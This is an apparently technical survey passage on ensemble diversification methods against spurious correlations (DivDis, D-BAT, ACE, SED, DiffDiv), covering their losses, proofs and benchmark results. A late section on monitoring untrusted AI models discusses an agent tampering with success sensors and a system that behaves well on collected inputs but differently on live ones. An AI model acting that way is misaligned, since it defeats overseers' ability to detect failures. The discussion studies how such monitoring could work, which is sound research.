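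π_g(x) = Πⱼ pⱼ(cⱼ|x)

If the lower bound for the group is r_g and the batch contains N target inputs, ACE selects the k_g = ⌊N r_g⌋ inputs with the highest π_g, where the brackets mean rounding down. It then treats the group's answers as if they were correct labels. Labels that come from a model's own predictions in this way are called *pseudo-labels*. The target loss is

L_T = Σ_g (λ_g / k_g) Σ_{selected x} Σⱼ −log pⱼ(cⱼ|x)

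where λ_g is a weight for each group.

Suppose one head gives a cow on sand a 60% chance of being a cow and the other gives it 30%. The probability of (cow, camel) is then 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. If both heads give a cow on grass a 95% chance of being a cow, its probability of (cow, camel) is 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.05, so the cow on sand ranks far higher. If ACE selects the cow on sand, the pseudo-labels are "cow" for the first head and "camel" for the second, and the loss is −log 0.6 − log 0.7 = 0.87. The cow on grass adds nothing to the target loss unless ACE selects it.

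One training step goes as follows:

1. Draw source and target batches and compute every head's predictions.
2. Compute π_g for every target input and every disagreement group.
3. Select the top k_g inputs in each group and assign their pseudo-labels.
4. Adjust the network to reduce the source loss plus the target loss, treating the selection as fixed.
5. Repeat with new batches and a new selection.

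In the image experiments, each batch had 64 target inputs. With an overall bound of 10% split equally between two groups, ACE selects three inputs per group. With a bound of 50%, it selects 16 per group. Selecting the top k is not differentiable, so the method alternates between selecting inputs and updating the weights.

The bound rises linearly from 0 to its final value r over the first T training periods, so after t periods it is min(t/T, 1) × r. Early in training, the heads' differences are small and partly random, so ACE selects only the inputs on which they disagree most and adds others as the heads become more distinct. When Daniels and colleagues removed this schedule, the version with a 50% bound performed much worse on data with a low mix rate, while the performance of the version with a 10% bound changed little.

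Equal bounds for each group can be wrong even when the overall bound is right. In one dataset of faces, the candidate rules are hair color and gender, and the source data contain only blond women and dark-haired men. At a mix rate of 50%, dark-haired women make up 49% of the target faces and blond men 1%. An overall bound of 10%, split equally, assigns 5% to each group, which is five times the share of blond men. For unbalanced data like these, Daniels and colleagues rank all input-group pairs together and select the top N × r, rounded up, so the selection can consist almost entirely of dark-haired women.

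The pseudo-labels are definite answers, so training on them rewards confident predictions. On the selected inputs, this pushes the heads' boundaries away from dense clusters of data and toward the gaps between them. Daniels and colleagues expect this to favor meaningful rules, on the assumption that human concepts also divide data at such gaps. They also report that the heads can train together stably, because each head learns from fixed labels within a step. However, they acknowledge that heads may use unrelated features to disagree, as long as they still fit the source labels.

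### Which objective gives the correct rules the lowest loss

If two heads had already learned exactly the animal rule and the ground rule, a good target loss would not push them away from those rules. Daniels and colleagues express this with the idea of a *proper scoring rule*, a loss that the correct answer minimizes. Here the correct answer is the full set of candidate rules, one per head, not just the intended rule.

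The table gives the target loss at three mix rates for two correct heads that each split the target inputs evenly between the two labels. For DivDis, the heads give definite answers. For D-BAT and ACE, each head gives its answer a probability of 99%. The ACE figures are averages per selected input.

| Target loss of two correct heads | Mix rate 10% | Mix rate 50% | Mix rate 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
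| **DivDis, mutual information** | 0.37 | 0 | 0.69 |
| **D-BAT, agreement term** | 3.53 | 1.97 | 0.02 |
| **ACE, bound of 10%** | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| **ACE, bound of 50%** | 3.70 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The rows use different scales, so comparing figures between methods is meaningless. The important quantity is each figure's distance above zero, the lowest possible value of all three losses.

For DivDis, the correct heads reach zero only when their answers are independent on the target data. That requires a mix rate of

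r* = P₁(0) P₂(1) + P₁(1) P₂(0)

which is 50% if either rule splits the inputs evenly. At a mix rate of 10%, knowing what the animal rule answers reveals a lot about what the ground rule answers, so the penalty pushes two correct heads apart. At 100%, each answer reveals the other completely. Uneven labels move the zero point. In the face data at a mix rate of 50%, hair color and gender would have to disagree on 59% of inputs to be independent.

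The D-BAT term is 0.02 where the correct heads disagree and 3.92 where they agree. At a mix rate of 10%, the average is 0.1 × 0.02 + 0.9 × 3.92 = 3.53. This average rises with confidence, reaching 5.59 if both heads raise their probabilities to 99.9%. If the second head instead output 50% on every target input, the average would be only 0.69, lower than the correct pair's average at any mix rate below about 83%. The correct pair's average can reach zero only at a mix rate of 100%.

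ACE gives two correct heads a loss near zero as long as no group's bound exceeds its actual share of the target data. If each head is 99% confident, the loss on each selected input is −log 0.99 − log 0.99 = 0.02, and it approaches zero as the heads become more confident. If the bound is 50% but the mix rate is 10%, both rules give the same answer on four fifths of the selected inputs. On each of these, the pseudo-label contradicts one of the heads and the loss is about 4.6, which raises the average to 3.70.

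These results support ACE's design, and in experiments Daniels and colleagues found that DivDis did best near a mix rate of 50% and D-BAT near 100%. But a proper loss may have many minima. Daniels and colleagues note that ordinary training with no target loss is also proper, since the correct heads have zero source loss. Two copies of the ground rule also have zero source loss, so ordinary training doesn't distinguish them from the correct heads. ACE with a bound of 10% rules out the two copies, but if the mix rate is 50%, heads that disagree on only a fifth of the disputed inputs can also reach zero loss. A higher bound requires more of the disagreement that the designers want, but it is also more likely to exceed the true mix rate.

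The proofs for DivDis and D-BAT also consider the target loss alone, whereas in training the source labels discourage false disagreement. Suppose h₁ gives its answers a probability of 1, and ordinary target photographs look exactly like source photographs. At a mix rate of 25%, these ordinary photographs make up 75% of the target data. With equal amounts of source and target data, the D-BAT objective on such a photograph is lowest when h₂ gives the correct label a probability of 1/(1 + 0.75α). This is 57% for α = 1 but 99% for α = 0.01. For a cow on sand, no source example counteracts the agreement term, so even a small α favors disagreement. This may explain why, according to Daniels and colleagues, the creators of D-BAT found values between 0.0001 and 0.01 effective. The source labels no longer provide this protection if the network can distinguish source from target photographs in some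 other way, such as by image quality, because it can then fit the source labels and reverse its answers on all the target data.

### More than two classes

With two classes, the only way to disagree with "cow" is to answer "camel", but with more classes there are several ways to disagree, and the choice of formula matters more. D-BAT reduces the problem to two classes by taking the class that one predictor ranks highest and combining all the others into "not this class". It then applies the same agreement term.

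Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, objected to this loss. They were working on a related problem, estimating how badly a finished classifier h might do on unlabeled target data. They train a second model, the *critic*, to agree with h on source inputs and disagree with it on target inputs. The *disagreement discrepancy* is the rate of disagreement on target data minus the rate on source data. If the critic's discrepancy from h is at least as large as the true labels' discrepancy from h, then

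target error of h ≤ source error of h + discrepancy between h and the critic

apart from a correction for the finite number of samples. For a classifier that follows the ground in the cow and camel example, the source error is zero and the animal rule has a discrepancy of 25%. A critic that finds the animal rule therefore gives a correct upper limit on the error. A critic that settles for 10% gives a limit that is too low, so the quality of the disagreement loss decides whether the estimate is safe.

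Each disagreement that Rosenfeld and Garg want to count is a yes-or-no fact about the critic's top answer, which gradient-based training can't use directly. Their smooth substitute for an input that h labels y is

(1 / log 2) log [ 1 + exp( s_y − average of the other scores ) ]

where s_y is the critic's raw score for class y before the network converts scores to probabilities. The loss is at least 1 whenever the critic still chooses y, so making it small on average forces the critic to disagree on most inputs. It is also convex in the scores, which means that it has no misleading local minima there. D-BAT's loss has neither property with three or more classes. If h is certain of y and the critic gives y 34% and two other classes 33% each, the critic still chooses y, but the D-BAT loss is only −log 0.66 = 0.42, or 0.60 after the same division by log 2. In Rosenfeld and Garg's experiments,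 critics trained with their loss found larger discrepancies than those trained with D-BAT's.

Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that, with three or more classes, a critic that minimizes Rosenfeld and Garg's smooth loss may not maximize the actual discrepancy, even given unlimited data and a network that can represent any function. They proved the same for a loss by Ginsberg and colleagues that rewards the critic for spreading its probability evenly over all the other classes.

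With the loss by Ginsberg and colleagues, the critic can still predict y when it should disagree. For example, if there are four classes and the source and target terms for an input have weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the critic should disagree with y because the target term counts for more. But the combined loss is lowest when the critic gives 40% probability to y and 20% to each of the other three classes, so its top answer is still y.

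The replacement that Marchant and colleagues propose is

−log(1 − probability of y)

which penalizes the probability of y and does not specify where the rest should go. D-BAT's term reduces to the same expression when the earlier predictor is certain of y, although Marchant and colleagues describe D-BAT as lacking a formal guarantee. With two classes, their loss is equivalent to the other two, so the choice between them makes no difference for cows and camels.

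Marchant and colleagues state that their loss passes the test for any number of classes, but this seems to need a further condition. In the four-class case, their loss depends only on the 40% given to y, so a split of 40%, 20%, 20% and 20% also minimizes it, even though the critic's top answer is still y. Their loss improves on the one by Ginsberg and colleagues by allowing the critic to put the remaining 60% on a single class without penalty, but it does not require the critic to do so.

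Across 130 combinations of a model and a change in the data, the loss found a larger discrepancy than Rosenfeld and Garg's in almost 80% of cases. In a test for harmful changes in heart-disease data with five classes, it raised a standard detection score (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) from 0.82 to 0.91 with only ten target samples. These experiments measured error estimates and the detection of changes in data, but did not test whether the loss produces better ensembles for choosing an intended rule.

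### A penalty that needs no target data

Designers sometimes have no unlabeled inputs from the conditions in which the model will be used. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, proposed an objective that uses only the labeled training data. It compares how models respond to small changes in their input instead of comparing their answers.

For model i, let gᵢ(h) be the score it gives to its top class when the input has features h. The gradient ∇gᵢ(h) lists how fast that score would change if each feature changed. For n models and K training examples, the objective is

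Σᵢ L_xent(i) + λ Σ_{i≠j} Σₖ ∇gᵢ(hₖ) · ∇gⱼ(hₖ)

where hₖ holds the features of example k and λ is the strength of the penalty. The dot product multiplies the two gradients feature by feature and adds the results. It is large when both models respond to the same features in the same way.

Suppose two numbers describe each photograph. The animal is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and the ground is +1 for grass and −1 for sand. An animal model that uses the first number as its score for "cow" has gradient (1, 0), and a ground model that uses the second has gradient (0, 1). The dot product of these gradients is 0, while the dot product of either with itself is 1. Both models give a cow on grass, the point (1, 1), a score of 1. Changing the grass to sand lowers the ground number by 2, so the animal model's score stays at 1 and the ground model's falls to −1.

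Teney and colleagues justify the penalty with the same reasoning for small steps away from a training example:

gᵢ(h) ≈ gᵢ(hₖ) + (h − hₖ) · ∇gᵢ(hₖ)

The source loss makes the first term on the right nearly equal for all models. If their gradients differ, their predictions diverge as the input moves away from the training data. The approximation is most accurate near a training example, and an image of a cow in a desert may be far from all of them.

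In their setup, small networks share one feature extractor and train in parallel. The main extra computation is second derivatives, and all the experiments ran on a single laptop. They first tried training the models in sequence, but despite much effort this never matched parallel training. Pagliardini and colleagues found the opposite. They attribute the weaker results of sequential training to each new model differing only slightly from the one before. On images made of four blocks, one of which held a handwritten digit, each model used another pixel of the digit and never moved to a different block. Such a model would probably not satisfy D-BAT, which requires models to give different answers on target inputs, not just to be sensitive to different pixels.

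Teney and colleagues also tried more elaborate similarity measures, including the angle between gradients and the determinant of a matrix of dot products, but none worked better than the plain sum. For features from a large pretrained network, however, multiplying each gradient by the feature values before taking the dot product worked clearly better.

On the four-block images, 32 independently trained models all relied on the digit, while sets trained with the penalty included models that used each of the four blocks. The result did not carry over to two-model ensembles on the version of Waterbirds with a complete correlation. Lee and colleagues, using their own implementation of the penalty, measured a worst-group accuracy of 33.4%, about the same as for two independent models. With only two models, it is unlikely that one will happen to use the intended feature. Without target data, the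 penalty favors any difference in gradients, whether or not it matters for the task, including sensitivity to changes that never occur in real photographs. The penalty's strength λ is also hard to choose. In an experiment on recognizing human activities, Teney and colleagues set it using the labeled test data because they found no reliable way to tune it without them.

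## Choosing the unlabeled inputs

The target losses of DivDis, D-BAT and ACE depend only on the predictors' predictions for the unlabeled inputs. If two rules give the same predictions for all of those inputs, swapping one rule for the other doesn't change the loss. For example, if we remove the three photographs of cows on sand and the two of camels on grass from the 20 target photographs, the animal rule and the ground rule agree on all 15 that remain, just as they do on the source data. The objective then doesn't favor an ensemble with both rules over one with two copies of the ground rule.

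The unlabeled set also determines which differences the ensemble can learn. For example, the photographers might have shot every cow in the morning and every camel in the evening, in both the source and the target data. The five mismatched photographs would then distinguish a head that uses the animal from one that uses the ground, but not from one that uses the light. A head that used only the light would classify all 20 target photographs correctly but misclassify cows photographed in the evening.

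Methods that learn from several labeled environments, as in the two-country example of Arjovsky and colleagues, have a similar limit. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) uses a number γ to measure how differently the environments alter the spurious correlations. When γ = 0, a learner may be unable to identify the stable features even with unlimited data. When γ is positive and the changes go in enough different directions, the stable features can be recovered, and in one setting the number of examples needed is proportional to 1/γ². Halving γ would then quadruple the number of examples needed, so a few varied environments can be more useful than many similar ones.

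### New combinations of features

D-BAT's result on color and shape, described earlier, is Theorem 3.1 of Pagliardini and colleagues. Its short proof depends on target inputs that combine the features in new ways. Let c be the color and s the shape, each either 0 or 1. Both equal the label in the source data, so there are two new combinations, (c, s) = (1, 0) and (0, 1), and each makes up half of the target data. Since the first predictor follows the color with certainty, the average agreement term is

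½ [ −log p₂(0 | 1, 0) − log p₂(1 | 0, 1) ]

This is zero only if the second predictor assigns probability 1 to label 0 for the first combination and to label 1 for the second. The source labels fix its predictions for (0, 0) and (1, 1), so in that case its predictions equal the shape for all four combinations.

Pagliardini and colleagues infer that D-BAT should learn a variety of features as long as the unlabeled data contain them in different combinations. The theorem supports a narrower claim. Its proof assumes that color and shape conflict on *every* target input. (The theorem's wording defines the target over triples of color, shape and label. Taken literally, this would give a third of the inputs matching features, but the proof leaves those out.)

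The theorem also allows only two features, which leaves only one option for the second predictor. If a third feature, such as size, also matches the label in the source data, there are six new combinations, and the agreement term is lowest when the second predictor reverses the color on all six. That predictor answers 0 when only size is 0, so it is not following shape, and it answers 0 when only shape is 0, so it is not following size. The objective therefore favors a rule that reverses the color unless all three features have the same value, and only the network's own biases could lead to a more useful rule.

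### Sensitivity to the mix rate

Most real collections of unlabeled data include ordinary inputs, on which the candidate rules agree. Benoit and colleagues analyzed the effect of these inputs using points in a square. The intended rule separates left from right, and the spurious rule separates top from bottom. The source points all lie in the upper-left and lower-right quarters, where the two rules give the same labels. Every predictor's boundary is a straight line through the center, and the first predictor follows the spurious rule. The second is trained with either D-BAT or DivDis-Seq, a version of DivDis that trains its predictors one after another.

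At a mix rate of 100%, D-BAT finds the intended rule and DivDis-Seq finds a diagonal boundary. At 50%, DivDis-Seq finds the intended rule and D-BAT finds the exact reverse of the spurious rule.

DivDis-Seq behaves this way because, with balanced labels, its second predictor must agree with the first on exactly half of the target inputs. Suppose there are 100 such inputs and the mix rate is 75%. The spurious and intended rules agree on the 25 ordinary inputs, so the second predictor must also agree with the spurious rule on 25 of the 75 disputed inputs, and it gets those wrong. At a mix rate of 100%, it gets half of the disputed inputs wrong. At 25%, it would have to disagree with the first predictor on 25 ordinary inputs as well as all 25 disputed ones.

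The D-BAT result at 50% looks strange because the reverse of the spurious rule mislabels every source example. It is not in the near-optimal set, and D-BAT's own derivation excludes it. Benoit and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that it "violates the ERM objective", meaning the ordinary loss on the source labels. Their proof assumes that all predicted probabilities are 0 or 1. Under that assumption, if the two predictors agree on a single target input, the D-BAT term is −log 0, which is infinite. They conclude that no source loss can outweigh this term.

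With cross-entropy, however, a single mislabeled source example also gives a loss of −log 0. The reversed rule and the intended rule then both have infinite total loss, so the argument can't be used to choose between them. The proof works if the source loss stays finite, as the share of wrong labels does.

With probabilities between 0 and 1, the outcome depends on the weight α. Under the simplifying assumptions used earlier, the D-BAT objective is lowest when the second predictor gives the correct label of an ordinary input a probability of

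1 / (1 + (1 − mix rate) × α)

At a mix rate of 50%, this drops below one half when α is greater than 2. Benoit and colleagues set α to 5 in their main image tests, which gives 29%, so by this estimate the second predictor would mislabel ordinary inputs. The reversal therefore results from strong weighting, which they chose in order to study the diversity term when training fully optimizes it. When they repeated the square task with small neural networks, D-BAT misclassified source points at mix rates of 50% and 75%.

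A smaller α did not solve the problem. Benoit and colleagues trained small networks on the images that pair digits with photographs of cars and trucks, and varied how often the pairing broke in the unlabeled images (the mix rate). D-BAT did best at a mix rate of 100% and DivDis at 50%, and accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points at other mix rates. Choosing the best α for each mix rate using labeled validation images did not change this pattern. Larger values of α generally gave better accuracy, so a weight small enough to protect the source labels may be too small to make the second predictor learn the photograph.

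The effect was much weaker on a version of the CelebA faces in which hair color is the intended feature and gender is the spurious one. The table gives average test accuracy.

| Mix rate of the unlabeled faces | 0% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **D-BAT** | 74.6% | 82.8% | 84.6% |
| **DivDis-Seq** | 73.2% | 86.1% | 84.8% |

Each method again did best at its expected mix rate, but moving to the other method's best setting lowered average accuracy by less than two points. Having no disputed faces lowered it by 10 to 13 points. On these data, including *some* disputed inputs in the unlabeled set mattered far more than including the right proportion. Worst-group accuracy might show a larger effect, since an average can hide failures on small groups.

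Daniels and colleagues ran a broader comparison on six datasets, at mix rates of 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. Three were simple artificial tasks, including the digits paired with cars and trucks. The others, all with complete correlations, were Waterbirds, CelebA and a language task in which negation words predict whether one sentence contradicts another. They measured how well two heads captured both candidate rules compared with ordinary training, and used the true test labels to match heads to rules.

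DivDis and D-BAT again did best at mix rates of 50% and 100%. ACE with a lower bound of 10% beat every other method at a mix rate of 10%, but its accuracy fell as the mix rate rose. With a bound of 50%, ACE led at mix rates of 50% and above and did poorly below that. For worst-group accuracy on the intended rule, however, ACE with the 50% bound came close to matching or beating all the other methods at every mix rate on the three realistic datasets, so a bound that is too high may do less harm than the theory suggests.

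The comparison may be somewhat unfair to D-BAT. Daniels and colleagues expect D-BAT's best weight to depend on the mix rate, but they tuned each method's weight only once per dataset, typically at a mix rate near 50%.

### Estimating the mix rate

Designers who knew the mix rate could choose a suitable loss or set ACE's bound just below the rate. Benoit and colleagues suggest combining several diversity losses based on an estimate of the rate, or collecting unlabeled data with the desired rate. Either approach requires measuring the rate. If designers suspect that the ground is a spurious feature, they can count the mismatches in a random sample of target photographs, but they cannot do this for a spurious feature nobody has noticed.

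Daniels and colleagues instead try to infer the rate from ACE's loss on held-out data. They run ACE with many bounds. As shown earlier, the target loss of two correct heads stays near zero until the bound exceeds the true mix rate. For example, if the two heads are 99% confident and the true rate is 25%, the average target loss is 0.02 with a bound of 20%, 0.79 with a bound of 30%, and 2.32 with a bound of 50%. The designers would pick the highest bound before the loss rises sharply.

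In experiments on four image datasets, the loss was a very strong signal of the mix rate on the artificial images but only a moderate one on Waterbirds and CelebA. Daniels and colleagues chose the highest bound whose loss was within the lowest 20% of the estimated range, and they say they set this 20% threshold ad hoc, using the true mix rates and test results. The experiments therefore show that the loss contains information about the mix rate, but they did not test whether designers could recover the rate without labels. The search also takes many training runs.

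A low loss shows that the heads can disagree on a certain share of target inputs while fitting the source labels, but not that they disagree for a relevant reason. If the network can find an irrelevant way to disagree on every target input, the loss may stay low at any bound, and the estimate will be too high.

### Unlabeled data from other conditions

Sometimes designers can collect unlabeled data, but not from the conditions in which the model will be used. Pagliardini and colleagues tested D-BAT both with unlabeled data that matched the test data and with unlabeled data that did not. For test images that paired a digit with a car or truck, the mismatched set paired digits with other subjects, such as frogs and cats. For pictures of clothing, the mismatched set used garments other than the coats and dresses in the test. For Camelyon17, a cancer-detection dataset with images from several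 hospitals, the mismatched set came from a different hospital than the test images.

| Test accuracy | Ordinary training | D-BAT, matched data | D-BAT, mismatched data |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Digits with clothing** | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| **Digits with cars or trucks** | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| **Camelyon17** | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |

D-BAT kept 86% of its improvement over ordinary training on the clothing images and two thirds of it on Camelyon17, but only about a third on the cars and trucks, possibly because pictures of frogs provide little evidence about what distinguishes a car from a truck. A second model can disagree with one that uses the digit by relying on almost any property of the frog picture that also fits the source labels. Shirts and trousers may have more in common with coats and dresses than frogs do with cars and trucks.

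On Office-Home, which contains pictures of 65 kinds of everyday objects in several styles, D-BAT hardly improved single models even when the unlabeled data matched the test data (51.1% against 50.4%). It brought no improvement when the unlabeled set was drawings and paintings and the test set was photographs. Office-Home has no built-in complete correlation, so the first model may not have had a large error from relying on one that D-BAT could correct.

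These figures are for the better of two models, and Pagliardini and colleagues chose it using labeled validation data. On the artificial datasets, the spurious feature was random in the validation images, so the researchers could use those labels to tell which model had learned the intended feature. The results show that unlabeled data need not match the conditions of use exactly, but not how to recognize a suitable mismatch in advance.

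### Telling source from target

A mismatch can also let the network disagree without learning a new feature. Suppose all the target photographs come from a camera that adds a slight blue tint. The second predictor could classify by the ground when there is no tint and reverse the answer when there is. It would fit every source label and disagree with the first predictor on every target photograph, which gives D-BAT's objective its lowest possible value. But it would still rely on the ground, so in the cow and camel example it would label the five mismatched photographs correctly and the 15 ordinary ones incorrectly.

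Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that D-BAT fails to produce useful diversity when telling source data from target data is easier than learning another feature. They found that larger networks needed a smaller α, which they attribute to how easily such networks find this kind of shortcut. Across their experiments, α ranged from 1 to 0.000001. They used the lowest value for Camelyon17, where it was also the smallest they tried, so an even smaller one might have worked better.

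DivDis penalizes a complete reversal, but a head can avoid the penalty with a similar shortcut. Suppose a head reversed its answers only on target photographs that were brighter than average. If brightness were unrelated to the ground, the head's mutual information with the ground rule would be close to zero. ACE limits how many target inputs its heads must disagree on, but they can also rely on unrelated features.

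To address this, Daniels and colleagues suggest borrowing methods that penalize differences between a network's internal representations of source and target data. This would make a blue tint harder to exploit. But a cow on sand is also a difference between the two datasets, so a penalty strong enough to remove every difference could also remove the information that separates the candidate rules.

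### Doing without collected target data

Designers who have no target data could try to create disagreement inputs from the source data. The simplest way is to search for a small change to a source input that makes two predictors disagree. Pagliardini and colleagues got this to work on a two-dimensional toy problem, but report that it doesn't work for deep networks on images. These networks are so sensitive to tiny pixel changes that the search nearly always finds a disagreement, whether or not the predictors use different features.

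Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, use difficult training examples instead ("OOD" stands for "out of distribution"). Their method, SED, applies D-BAT's agreement term to every labeled example, with the weight

ensemble's loss on the example / (average loss in the batch)²

Early in training, an example with a loss of 4 in a batch that averages 2 gets a weight of 1. Later, an example with a loss of 1 in a batch that averages 0.5 gets a weight of 4. Both losses are twice the batch average, but SED pushes the models harder to disagree once the ensemble is more reliable. To save computation, SED compares only one random pair of models in each batch and trains only the last two layers of a large pretrained network.

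This made it possible to train ensembles on the 1.28 million images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. Averaging the predictions of 50 models, SED reached 53.8% accuracy on ImageNet-R, a test set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions, compared with 48.5% for models that differed only in their training settings. SED was less accurate on ordinary validation images, at 83.6% against 85.5%.

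The accuracy of the best single model is more relevant for choosing one intended predictor. On ImageNet-R, SED had almost no advantage by this measure, as its best member scored 45.8% and the best member of the comparison ensemble scored 45.6%. On Waterbirds, the best of four SED models had a worst-group accuracy of 83.5%, compared with 78.3% for a parallel version of D-BAT and 87.2% for DivDis, which used separate unlabeled data.

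The ordinary version of Waterbirds has 240 mismatched training images, which are the kind of hard examples that SED can emphasize. When the background and the type of bird are completely correlated, there are no such images. A classifier that follows the background would still find blurred or unusual pictures hard, but models can disagree on those without using the bird. SED also trains its models to disagree on examples whose labels they are supposed to fit. When Rubinstein and colleagues selected an SED ensemble for its ability to detect corrupted images, its accuracy on ordinary validation images was only 1.0%.

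Another option is to generate the missing combinations of features. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* (2023), Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues train a diffusion model, which produces images by gradually removing noise, on source data whose features are completely correlated. The model can generate combinations it has never seen, such as a heart in a color that no heart had in the source data. Their method, DiffDiv, then trains an ensemble to fit the real images and disagree on about 3,000 generated ones.

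After very little training, the generator produces poor images. Later, for a period, its images look more like the data but still include new combinations. With further training, it reproduces the source data more exactly and new combinations become rare. Scimeca and colleagues measured these changes on a dataset of simple colored shapes, using a classifier trained on all the combinations. Designers facing a complete correlation would not have such a classifier.

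They then trained 100 networks for each dataset and each of five diversity losses, and counted how many relied mainly on the easiest feature. The table gives the range across the five losses.

| Share of networks using the shortcut | No diversity loss | Real images with new combinations | DiffDiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Colored shapes (color)** | 100% | 84–99% | 89–96% |
| **UTKFace (ethnicity)** | 100% | 62–94% | 77–98% |
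| **CelebA (pale skin)** | 100% | 86–100% | 91–100% |

Most of the networks trained with diffusion-guided diversity still used the shortcut, although the abstract describes the approach as "sufficient to remove dependence on shortcut cues". A few exceptions among 100 networks could still be useful, because a selection procedure needs only one good predictor. On the colored shapes, however, at most 2% of the DiffDiv networks relied on shape. The networks' average accuracy on validation data like the source data also fell, from 100% to between 76% and 92%. Some of the networks that stopped using color may therefore have stopped fitting the source labels too, and the method needs networks that differ while still fitting those labels.

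*Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) trains spiking networks, whose units communicate through discrete pulses, on satellite and aerial images. During training, each image has a 30% chance of being blurred. The heads learn the correct labels for the clear images and learn to give different predictions for the blurred ones. The method aims to detect unfamiliar images, an easier task than finding the intended rule. Blurring a picture of a cow on grass changes neither the animal nor the background, so it does not supply the combinations that Theorem 3.1 requires.

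### Situations missing from every unlabeled set

Daniels and colleagues hope to apply ACE to monitoring AI models that their operators do not trust. Choosing the unlabeled inputs is especially difficult there, because the situations that matter most may be ones nobody foresaw. Some may arise only from the model's own actions, and the model may be able to distinguish real situations from the ones its designers collected.

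This objection is weaker than it seems, because the unlabeled set only needs inputs on which the candidate rules disagree, not the decisive situations themselves. A cow on sand separates the animal rule from the ground rule, and the resulting animal classifier may then work for a cow on snow, even though nobody collected such an image. D-BAT's partial success with frogs and with images from another hospital is modest evidence for this kind of transfer.

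The objection is much stronger for rules that differ only in situations that the unlabeled set lacks. For example, a classifier might use the animal to label daytime photographs but the ground to label night ones. If the unlabeled set has no night photographs, this classifier gives the same answers on it as the intended rule. If mismatched animals at night make up one in 100,000 inputs, a random set of 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of including one, and a single example would have little influence on training.

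A further difficulty arises when a system's own actions affect the inputs, because the inputs then depend on what the system has learned. In one test of ACE, a predictor had to distinguish real successes from cases in which an AI agent had tampered with the sensors that report whether it has done its job. About 10% of the unlabeled cases were fakes, so the two candidate rules, "the sensors report success" and "the job succeeded", disagreed on those cases. If the designers had collected their data before any agent learned to tamper, the rules would have agreed on all of it. An agent that searches for ways to satisfy the predictor may also find cases that no earlier agent produced.

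The hardest case is a system that can distinguish the collected inputs from live ones, because it could follow the intended rule on the collected inputs and another rule on the live ones. This resembles the shortcut with the blue tint, except that the clue now separates *both* training sets from deployment. The system doesn't need to intend to deceive, since a date stamp could be enough to tell the inputs apart. No loss on the collected inputs can distinguish such a rule from the intended one, however many inputs there are.

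Operators can respond by repeatedly adding live inputs to the unlabeled set, retraining the ensemble, and labeling some of the inputs on which its members disagree. This brings in new situations, including those created by the system's actions. But it cannot prevent the first failure, which matters if the damage is irreversible. Operators must also decide which live inputs to examine. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) warns that a model that has learned a spurious correlation can be highly confident on inputs that it gets wrong, so a search for uncertain predictions will miss them. A diverse ensemble is better at finding these inputs only if one of its members has learned a rule that gives a different answer on them.

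The system could instead abstain whenever the members disagree and leave the decision to a person. Some evidence suggests that members also disagree on inputs outside the unlabeled data used in training. Pagliardini and colleagues trained ensembles to recognize five classes of images and used five other classes as the unlabeled set. On a third collection, CIFAR-100, most of the D-BAT ensemble's top probabilities were below 0.7, while ordinary ensembles often gave probabilities above 0.9. Rubinstein and colleagues used disagreement among SED models to detect images from outside ImageNet's classes. On one collection of such images, their detection score was 0.941 out of 1, compared with 0.911 for the averaged confidence of an ordinary ensemble.

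Abstaining when ensemble members disagree is useful only if they usually agree on ordinary inputs. In *Trust Me, I Know the Way* (2025), a three-member ensemble trained on digits whose color perfectly predicted the label became fully confident and disagreed on virtually all the test images. A system that abstained on disagreement would have referred nearly every image to a person. Abstaining also fails if every member switches to the same unintended rule in deployment, because no disagreement triggers a referral.

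Synthetic inputs could cover situations that are too rare or dangerous to collect. A generator such as DiffDiv's can recombine features that occur in its training data, but it has no information about features absent from that data. Designers could describe other situations by hand, but only ones they have thought of. Synthetic inputs must also look real enough that the system doesn't treat them differently from real ones. With DiffDiv, producing new combinations conflicts with looking real, because the generator produces them most readily before it has learned to reproduce real images accurately.

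## Choosing the network and its pretrained features

Target losses reward disagreement on the unlabeled inputs, but many rules can produce the same amount of disagreement. Benoit and colleagues prove that every pair in a set of predictors can disagree on at least half of the target inputs even if none does better than guessing. Whether any predictor follows the intended rule therefore depends on which rules the network learns most easily. Designers influence this by choosing the network's architecture, its *pretraining* (earlier training on other data), and how much of the network the predictors share.

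### Separate networks, shared backbones and frozen features

D-BAT trains a complete network for each predictor, while DivDis trains several heads together with the backbone they share. Freezing a pretrained backbone and training only the heads takes the least compute.

ViT-L/16, an image network with roughly 300 million parameters, converts each photograph into 1,024 numbers called features. A linear head that separates cows from camels has one weight per feature plus a constant, or 1,025 parameters. The table gives the number of parameters that training adjusts.

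| | 2 predictors | 10 predictors | 100 predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Separate networks** | 600 million | 3 billion | 30 billion |
| **Heads on a trainable backbone** | 300 million + 2,050 | 300 million + 10,250 | 300 million + 102,500 |
| **Heads on a frozen backbone** | 2,050 | 10,250 | 102,500 |

Even 100 heads add only about 0.03% to the backbone. Separate networks are less demanding than they appear in the table, because D-BAT trains them one at a time and the designers need to deploy only the one they select. Training time still grows with each predictor.

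With a frozen backbone, a program can run each photograph through the network once, store the features, and reuse them in every later experiment. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2023) did this in *Project and Probe* and completed nearly 30,000 training runs within 24 hours on four ordinary processors, or about 12 seconds of processor time per run.

The designs also limit how the predictors can differ. Separate networks can differ in every layer and even in architecture. Heads on a trainable backbone share features, but the disagreement loss changes those features too. If the backbone represents only the ground, the loss can push it to represent the animal as well. Heads on a frozen backbone can only weight the existing features differently.

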